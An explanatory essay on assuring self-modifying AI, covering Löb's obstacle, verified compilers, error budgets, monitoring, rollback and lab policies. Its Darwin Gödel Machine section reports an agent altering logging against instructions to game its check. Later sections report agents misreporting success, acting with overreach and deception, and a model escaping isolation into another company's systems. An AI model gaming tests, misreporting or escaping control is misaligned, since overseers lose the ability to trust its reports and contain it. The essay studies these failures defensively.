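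1. I may install the new planner only if I can prove in T that everything it does will be safe.
2. The new planner acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe.
3. I can read its code, so I can prove in T that for every action it takes, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
4. If T contains a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
5. Therefore everything the new planner does will be safe.

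T cannot prove step 4 in general. If φ stands for "this action is safe" and □φ for "T proves φ", then step 4 is □φ → φ. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The old planner can therefore use step 4 only for actions it has already proved safe without it. It would have to work out every action of the new planner in advance, which is impossible if the new planner is cleverer or will face situations nobody has foreseen.

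The short proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

- If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ. T can follow this argument too, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
- Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is what ψ means, so T has just proved ψ. T therefore proves □ψ, and from that φ.

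If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem therefore implies Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Adding step 4 to T as an axiom would be a mistake, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The enlarged theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves that every rewrite is safe.

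Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also give an example of the mistake, which they call the procrastination paradox. A system wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. With an ordinary theory, the system cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents a real error as well as blocking good rewrites.

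The obstacle also applies to Gödel machines, although Schmidhuber argues that a proof of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof and happen to choose the best possible action.

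### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is a sequence of theories. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each later theory adds the axiom that everything provable in the previous one is true. A planner that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. But each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, and after seven rewrites the planner reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor.

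Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next can be trusted, so a system can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This trust covers only statements that some condition holds at every moment, where a computer could check the condition at any given moment. That could include "The vessel is always below 200 degrees," if the plant's model is computable, but not "The button will eventually be pressed." A run-time monitor likewise cannot enforce a requirement that something eventually happen if there is no deadline.

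Another approach, model polymorphism, has been implemented in working software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted to verify a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they modelled the logic of the proof assistant HOL4 inside HOL4 itself and showed that certain statements provable in the inner copy are true in the outer one. The method needs an extra axiom strong enough to provide a model of set theory. The work also exposed practical difficulties that the theory had not predicted, mostly in how the logic handles types. They left even toy systems that reason this way for future work.

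Another approach is to replace proof with probabilistic reasoning, where Löb's theorem does not hold. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch first results for systems that choose the option with the highest expected value. They assume that a system's rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on its internal workings. Under this assumption, a system that chooses a single plan covering every possible situation gains nothing by modifying itself, because some plan without the modification produces the same behaviour. But no powerful system could choose its whole plan at once.

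For systems that decide one step at a time, Demski and colleagues' theorem holds only under a stronger assumption, that the system never gets stuck with a worse outcome because of what it expects itself to choose. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". In one of their examples, a system chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too and earn only $5. An earlier attempt to use probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox.

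*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes new logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to weaken something that Löb's proof relies on, such as the rule that if a system has proved a statement, it can also prove that it has done so. A system that uses the weaker logic can therefore draw fewer conclusions about its own reasoning.

These results are mathematically interesting, but none is ready for use in a plant. They also concern whether a property survives self-modification, so a harmful goal could survive as easily as a safe one.

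### Checking each new version from outside

The obstacle arises when the old planner has to approve decisions it cannot foresee, based on proofs that nobody has written yet. Engineers can avoid it by checking one version at a time, using a proof checker and a specification kept outside the planner. On Tuesday night, the planner submits a new program and a proof that this program never commands full power above 190 degrees, whatever its inputs. The theorem is about the program's code and does not mention what T can prove, so Löb's theorem is not relevant.

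To conclude that a statement is true because T proves it, the engineers must decide to trust the checker and its theory, and they add that decision to the list of assumptions. They can also prove that the installer never installs a program without an accepted proof, but they cannot prove in T that every program accepted this way will meet its specification, because that would again require step 4.

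The obstacle arises again if the planner tries to replace the checker with one that uses the same theory. The usual solution is to reason about the new checker in a stronger theory. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the rules of the theorem prover HOL Light are sound, and that a version of its kernel follows them. The proof of the Lean checker con-leche similarly assumes that set theory is consistent. People should decide whether to accept such an assumption, so the planner should have no way to change the checker on its own.

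### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers are the best existing example of proved software that takes part in its own replacement, because developers often compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how this can go badly wrong. His example was a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to a login program. It also recognises its own source code and adds the malicious code to every new version of itself, even after developers have removed that code from the source.

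A correctness proof can prevent this. Suppose a compiler has been proved to preserve the behavior of every source program. If the compiler is written in the language it compiles, the proof also covers its own source code. The compiled compiler therefore behaves like the original and is also correct. By induction, so is each later version compiled by the one before it. No version has to rely on proofs produced by another, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

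The compiler for the CakeML language has a proof that covers the case where it compiles itself. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) went further in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* and let a running program compile new code and add it to itself. The new and old code can call each other.

The hard part was defining what the added code means. The compiler translates each program in more than 30 passes, and by the end only bytes remain. The proof uses an imaginary record of the source of every program that will be added during the run. Before new bytes run, the proof compares them with what the compiler would produce from the recorded source. The record and the comparison exist only in the proof, not in the real program. The invariant is that before and after each addition, all the code fits together as if the compiler had translated it in one go.

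Sewell and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover the steps that make new code executable, such as clearing the processor's instruction cache. They also note that the feature works only on one family of processors under Linux, and that the program never frees the memory that holds added code and stops with an error when memory runs out. A theorem about a compiled program's results doesn't limit how long the program takes to run, so a recompiled shutdown program could issue the right command too late.

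The compiler is also easy to specify. A new version may be faster, but the programs it produces must behave as before. A better burner planner has to choose different settings from the old one, so the engineers can't use "behaves as before" as its specification. They have to write down what any acceptable planner must do.

### A small layer that the system cannot edit

One answer is to specify only a small part and leave the rest free to change. Sewell and colleagues wanted to add code to a running program mainly to build Candle, a theorem prover that has itself been proved correct. Its users write new functions in the middle of a session and run them immediately. Even if these functions are wrong, they cannot produce a false theorem, because the language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating an object of the type "theorem".

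The plant can do the same with dangerous commands. The Simplex design already keeps the monitor and the backup out of the planner's reach. It assumes nothing about the main controller except its physical limits, so it still works if the controller rewrites itself every night. The engineers should protect the shutdown program and the 200-degree limit in the same way. They have to prove that the planner cannot reach the valve except through the monitor. They should also consider routes outside the software, such as a maintenance laptop or a technician who follows the planner's advice.

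In 2013, MIRI suggested a similar design for advanced AI, in which developers prove only that the top layer, which controls the rest, is correct. This is probably the most useful design available now, but it can prevent only the harms that the top layer recognises. For example, a layer that checks only a vessel's temperature will allow a planner to ruin the product as long as the vessel stays cool.

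The engineers can go further and require every update to carry a proof, as with proof-carrying code. Proofs have an advantage over tests here. If tests let a dangerous update through on one night in 10,000, the chance that at least one gets through over ten years, or 3,650 nights, is about 31 percent. The risk does not build up this way with proofs, because they all rely on the same specification and checker. If those are right, all 3,650 updates meet the specification. Yudkowsky made the same point about the steps of a single proof, arguing that in a consistent system ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten.

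But if the specification has a gap, the planner has 3,650 chances to find it. It will tend to find gaps that raise production, because it is searching for ways to increase production. The missing rule about valve wear is therefore probably more dangerous here than in a human-written program.

### What can be proved about a neural network

If the planner is a neural network, the engineers need a theorem about its weights. They can prove limits on its outputs for a given range of inputs. The basic method is to start with the input range and calculate limits on each layer's outputs in turn.

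For example, take a tiny network that sets the burner. Its input x runs from 0, when the vessel is at the limit, to 1, when it is at least 100 degrees cooler. Its output y is the fraction of full power:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. Since x lies between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for a = 1 and b = 0 together, which no input produces. The engineers can fix this by splitting the range of x at 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The property therefore holds for every input.

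Each unit like b can double the number of cases, so a hundred of them could give 2¹⁰⁰ cases, about 10³⁰. Practical tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of this splitting. They can prove that a small controller stays within its limits, or that no small change to a particular image alters the label the network gives it. If the network is small, the engineers can run the tool again each time the planner retrains it.

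Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, reported that formal methods were starting to work on networks with more than 100 million weights. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied in effect that even a very small language model has a few billion weights, far more than the tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for property-based testing, added that a proof is irrelevant to the real network if it ignores rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

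A bigger problem is deciding what to prove. The claim that every probability is between 0 and 1 concerns only numbers in the network, but whether the system is harmless also depends on people, machines and events outside it. If an AI system sends an email, its developers could prove that the message is under 200 words. To prove that it does no harm, they would need a definition of harm and a model of everyone who might read it.

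In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Vassev, a researcher who has worked on software for space missions, says that engineers can formalise properties they can measure or count, but not ethics, feelings or even "the car never injures a pedestrian". He would replace the pedestrian requirement with rules for particular dangerous situations, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour near a school, or switching off the engine if the brakes fail close to pedestrians. Engineers can prove rules like these if the car can reliably recognise a school, but they still have to judge whether the rules cover enough situations.

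### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* took a middle position in 2013, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain cipher was as hard as factoring a large number, though nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the cipher much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, an attack the proof did not cover. Another team published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and others had broken it by 2009 because its four-page proof contained a mistake.

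MIRI concluded that, for both AI and ciphers, proofs give more confidence than any other method but never certainty. A machine-checked proof would probably have exposed the 2007 mistake, but not the missing attack. MIRI also claimed that an advanced AI system without a proof "definitely won't work", a much stronger claim than its examples support.

Other researchers want to rely more on proof. Their proposal for guaranteed safe AI requires a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Dalrymple, who directed a programme on this at Britain's research funding agency ARIA, argues that tests will not be enough because a powerful AI can find situations beyond human experience. For example, programs that play the board game Go far better than any person still lose to certain strange strategies. Dalrymple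 concedes that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but expects it will eventually be possible to model the physics and the social conditions that people depend on.

Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification in general, thinks that proofs about a model only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. That person might do better to spend the time listing the dangers and examining them directly. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro about machines that synthesise DNA. Building a machine that could prove a sequence safe for humans would take perhaps a thousand years of progress in biology.

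Omohundro replies that a safety board would approve a list of sequences, so the machine would not have to judge biology. The proof would show only that nobody can make the machine produce anything else. Omohundro agrees that large networks are too complicated to verify, and proposes putting a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof.

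This answers the objection about biology, but the proof covers only the lock, so the safety of the list depends on the board. A laboratory that needs a new sequence also has to wait for approval. Gatekeepers therefore suit machines like the burner, whose safe actions people can list or describe in advance. They help much less with a system that writes emails or gives advice.

Andrew Dickson similarly objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Omohundro answered that the basic laws of physics cover everyday events, and that engineers already work with good simplified models. Both can be right, since engineers can prove useful things about a steel vessel because they have measured how steel behaves, but nobody has a comparable model of an ecosystem or an election. When pressed, Omohundro described the narrower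 aim of protecting software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI, without proving that the AI itself behaves well.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI, because ordinary software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A user can also easily turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro accepts this danger and sees it as a reason to build gatekeepers into the machines that such a loop would control.

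Since that exchange, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as the 123 libraries show. This strengthens the case for gatekeepers and for updates that carry proofs, but it does little to answer Hatfield-Dodds's main objection, because a proof that takes less work to produce does not make a model of the world any more accurate.

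## Testing, monitoring and rolling back an AI system that changes itself

A proof can show that the burner planner reaches the valve only through the monitor, but not that a new version of the planner will make better decisions than the previous one. For that, the engineers need evidence from running it. When the planner proposes its nightly rewrite, the engineers can prove as much as possible about the change, test the rest on unseen cases, and run the new version under a monitor while keeping the old one ready. They then accept the change or roll it back. Ordinary critical software goes through these steps too, but some of them work less well when a program writes its own replacement.

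### Fixing what has changed

A colleague can read the lines a programmer changes in the shutdown program, but retraining a neural network may change every weight slightly, and nobody can tell from the new weights what the planner will do differently. Engineers can still freeze the proposed version and record its checksum, so that they install exactly what they tested.

The engineers should count the planner's notes, tools and settings as part of the version, along with its code and weights, and freeze them all between updates. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines a risk it calls "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. If the planner keeps notes on past shifts and reads them before it chooses a schedule, a mistaken note that the temperature sensor reads too high could change its behaviour more than a night of retraining,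 even though no update has taken place.

They also need to know whether they are approving one trained network or a procedure for training networks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that tests of a trained network do not certify the procedure that produced it, because the next run may turn out differently. The network produced each night therefore needs its own tests.

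Proofs carry over best to a system that changes itself, because engineers can rerun the proofs about a small network and keep the monitor and the shutdown program where the planner can't edit them. Wu and colleagues also protect the testing. The system may not alter the tests, the acceptance rule or the record of earlier attempts, and people who want to change any of these must justify the change separately.

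### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with benchmark tests. Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code, and it works on its own code. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the tools and working methods around it change. Each round has four steps:

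1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

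SWE-bench is a collection of repair tasks from real Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of them, up from 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

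Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20 percent and each attempted 200 tasks, the luckiest would score about 27 percent. This effect is too small to explain a score of 50 percent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although its development included none of Polyglot's tasks. This result is better evidence of a real gain than the 50 percent score.

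The archive matters because the best agent's ancestors twice scored below their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended this line before it produced the best agent. Engineers can't install a worse planner at the plant in the hope that its descendants will be better, so they should keep such an archive in a simulator and apply a stricter rule to the version that controls the burner.

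Later systems allow more kinds of change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so the engineers would have no time to test a change before the agent uses it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that generates their modifications, which Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. This is less worrying if the system can't alter the tests or the installer, because Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds however the system comes up with its proposals.

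### When a system games its tests

Zhang and colleagues also recorded a case in which the system defeated the check used to score it. The language model sometimes invented test results instead of running the tests, and they asked the system to fix this. A check scored each agent from 0 to 2 by searching its logs for signs of invented results. One agent scored 1.67 by improving the detection of these results and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by altering the logging that the check relied on, although it had been instructed not to change the logging and the original problem remained.

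The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and they found that agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible. Hiding the code therefore helps, but in this case the agent could still reach the logs. A conventional shutdown program never rewrites its own test bench, so engineers in other industries rarely have to protect the bench from the program they are testing.

Even rare cheating matters when updates are frequent. If the planner gamed its tests in 0.8 percent of updates, independently each time, the chance that it did so at least once in 100 updates would be about 55 percent.

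*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. This list can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody counted the sessions without incidents, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside laboratories.

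The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test using information it was not meant to have and would not have in real use. People reviewed every case of cheating NIST reported, but its search may have missed others. NIST (2025) encourages other evaluators to search their test transcripts for cheating. If the system at the plant suddenly gets a perfect score, the engineers should read the logs before they install anything.

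### An error budget for many updates

Even if the planner never games its tests, a harmful version will sometimes pass by luck. Suppose 1 proposed change in 10 is harmful and the tests miss 1 harmful change in 100. Each update then has a 0.1 percent chance of installing an undetected harmful change. Over 1,000 updates, or less than three years of nightly rewrites, the chance that this happens at least once is:

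1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total chance below 5 percent, the engineers would have to reduce the chance per update to about 1 in 20,000. This is much less of a problem for a team that changes its software only twice a year.

Wu and colleagues' solution is to fix the total for the system's whole life and give each attempted update a share of it. With a total of 5 percent, the tests at attempt k may accept a bad version with a probability of at most:

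0.05 / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added. The first K shares total 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which stays below 5 percent however many updates there are. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the attempts aren't independent.

Wu and colleagues use the budget to test whether a new version has a higher average score than the old one. It also works with the earlier test-count formula. Suppose the engineers want each accepted planner to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and they accept it only if it passes every test. If they set 1 − c in the formula to the attempt's share, they get:

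| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Tests without a failure | Chance of passing for a planner that fails once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,786 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,693 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,210 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 16,804 | 19% |

The number of tests grows slowly, but by the hundredth attempt the rule rejects about 70 percent of planners that are ten times better than required (last column). Rejected attempts also use up their shares, because otherwise the planner could keep trying until one attempt passed by chance.

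The first 100 attempts need about 1.03 million tests in total. If the engineers know that there will be exactly 100, they can give each an equal share, 0.05 percent. Each attempt then needs 7,598 tests, and the total falls to about 760,000.

A limit on testing time eventually stops all progress. If the plant can run only 10,000 tests a night, even a perfect planner can't pass from the 33rd attempt onwards. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt is limited, the expected number of accepted updates over the system's whole life is finite. Starting a new risk budget every year avoids this, but five yearly budgets of 5 percent allow a total risk of up to 25 percent.

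The experiments give mixed support to the method. In one, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted changes after a quick screening on eight cases, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. When it used the error budget, no run did, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 percent test at each update was just as successful and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

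In four simulated settings, the ordinary test wrongly accepted a change in between 3 and 4 percent of runs, and the budget reduced this to 0.2 percent or less. However, nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected useful changes, so the final performance was worse. The main argument for the budget is therefore its guarantee, which the ordinary test lacks.

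That guarantee covers only the score being tested. A planner that earns a little more on 999 days and ruins the vessel on the thousandth might still have a better average, and Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses. The engineers need a separate test for dangerous failures, with its own share of the budget.

Two systems from 2026 have similar rules, according to a later revision of Wu and colleagues' paper. Biswa Sengupta's SEA, released in July, reuses the error budget inside a larger agent. It leaves open whether the whole system remains safe when the agent's changes alter the data used to judge it. Safe Harness, released in September, separates two reasons progress may stop: the system may no longer propose anything good, or the available tests may be too weak to confirm a good proposal.

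### Why old tests stop working

All these figures assume that the engineers freeze the new planner before they draw its tests. Suppose they instead reuse the same 3,688 cases every night and feed the results back to the planner. A planner that had stored the right answers to those cases would be certain to pass, even if it failed on everything else. The first share of the budget allows a bad version only a 2.5 percent chance of passing, so the 5 percent total would no longer hold. A planner usually adapts to the test set gradually, as each night's results give it a little more information about the cases.

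Wu and colleagues avoided it in a trial with an image classifier. They reserved 49,968 images for confirmation only. After freezing each candidate version, they drew 25,000 of these images at random, with repeats allowed. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right, so the system installed the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but on the new draws the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the version it had. The calculation is valid even if an image is drawn more than once, but it applies only to those 49,968 images.

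New tests are also unreliable if the planner's behaviour depends on features found only in the tests. Suppose that during training it came to behave well only when a quirk of the simulator is present, such as readings that are always whole numbers. The tests then show almost nothing about its behaviour in the plant, whether there are 3,000 of them or 3 million. The search for higher scores can produce this dependence without anyone intending it.

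A new planner also changes the situations it will meet. If Monday's planner keeps the vessel at 180 degrees and Tuesday's keeps it at 188 to raise production, a sudden jump of 15 degrees that used to be harmless now exceeds the limit. Monday's logs contain hardly any such emergencies, so the engineers have to draw the test cases from a simulation of the plant with Tuesday's planner in charge.

Small losses can also add up. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this problem, which they called "bio-creep", in medical prediction software in 2021. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last, 50 updates that each lose a tenth of a percentage point leave the software 5 points worse than the version regulators first approved. A sensible precaution is to compare every candidate with that first version as well as with the latest one.

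### Running the new version under a monitor

A planner that passes its tests can first run in shadow mode, connected to the sensors but not to the burner. It can then take control, with the monitor and the fixed low flame as backup. The Simplex design suits the plant well, but it depends on a simple measure of danger, such as temperature. No such measure exists for an AI agent that writes software and sends messages, so developers often use other AI models to judge its actions.

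OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Probes first examine the activity inside the model's network. A second model then reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond to what these find. This resembles the monitors on aircraft, for which Littlewood and Rushby could multiply two probabilities because a small monitor that has been proved correct may be perfect. A learned reviewer almost certainly isn't perfect, and it may well miss the same difficult cases that the main model gets wrong, so engineers have to measure how often the two fail together.

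They also have to repeat that measurement for new versions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Extra copies of the same model add very little as reviewers. Suppose one copy of the planner misses 10 percent of harmful updates, and a flaw shared by every copy accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points. A hundred copies together would still miss that 8 percent. Models from different companies also share many errors, so a thermometer or a proved limit is a better second check where available.

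A monitor also has to act in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. An agent taking one action a second could take around 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

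OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room goes down, much as the plant's timer cuts off the fuel when no accepted schedule is in force. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into a program. This is a good design, but it shortens only the time between the decision and the halt. In the September incident, nearly all the delay came earlier, while people were working out what had happened.

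### Keeping a version to go back to

Rollback, or reloading an earlier version of the software, is an old remedy that airlines used in 2025 to repair most of the affected A320s. For the planner, the engineers have to restore the whole frozen version, including its notes. If they restore Monday's weights but leave Tuesday's notes, the old planner will act on the mistakes the new one wrote there. They also have to store the old versions where the planner can't alter them, and practise the switch before they need it.

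Keeping one old version is not enough, because an update's harm may appear only after several more updates. Suppose update 40 makes the planner switch the burner more often, and the valve wears out at update 60. The engineers must go back to version 39, and versions 40 to 60 are all suspect because each was built from the one before. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is useful here because it records every agent's ancestry, so people can find all the descendants of a bad change.

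Version 39 may no longer be suitable, though. If the plant fitted a stronger burner at update 50, version 39 has never controlled that burner. The fixed low flame should therefore take over first, and version 39 should return only after passing tests under current conditions.

Restoring a saved version of a program doesn't undo what the program has already done, such as wearing down a valve or sending emails. Wu and colleagues note that developers can often restore a saved version but may not recover the resources already spent. During a trial period, engineers should therefore block irreversible actions or require a person to approve them.

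They should also write down the conditions for a rollback before they install a new version. The earlier rule for alarms suggests setting the threshold very low. If a needless rollback costs $500 in lost production and a harmful planner could cause a $50 million accident, rolling back is worthwhile whenever the probability of an accident is above about 1 in 100,000. A false alarm would be much more dangerous if it made an aircraft switch controllers during a landing.

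After a rollback, the planner may well propose the same change again the next night, because it is still working from the same data. The engineers should add the case that went wrong to a permanent set of tests, but they can't count it towards the 3,688 or more unseen cases, because the planner may have learned to handle it by then.

Before returning a model to internal use, OpenAI similarly replayed situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay is a good way to check for known problems, but it provides only weak evidence about new ones.

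### How AI companies decide to go ahead

AI companies face the same decision on a larger scale, because they use their current models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞:

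| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, with access to the company's code and internal systems | The model's own behaviour, filters that block dangerous uses, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The model's own behaviour, filters, and investigation after the event |

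OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when a research model broke out of isolation and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It now relies mainly on isolation during research because, by its own account, it can't yet depend on a model's training alone to prevent harm. The second stage deserves the most attention here because that is when a model first gets access to the systems OpenAI uses to develop and run its models, and so could influence its successor.

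In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, like those in other industries, as a distant goal and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In the plant's assurance case, engineers can claim that a channel fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000 because they know what a demand is. One reason this is harder for a general AI system is that nobody has a comparable list of the situations it will meet or an agreed oracle for judging what it does.

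Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research and development, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Its chief executive proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for any model that is much more capable than earlier ones. The "speed limits" that Amodei (2026) recommends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

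Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, estimates that a 14-day wait before every such use would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland supports waiting periods but considers these too short, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

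A simulator running one independent test a second would complete 1.2 million tests in 14 days. If none failed, the test-count formula would support a failure probability below about 1 in 400,000 with 95 percent confidence. But 14 days of trouble-free use in a single deployment would support only a claim of less than one incident every 4.7 days, and 90 days would support less than one a month. Most of the benefit of waiting therefore has to come from people deliberately looking for problems during that time.
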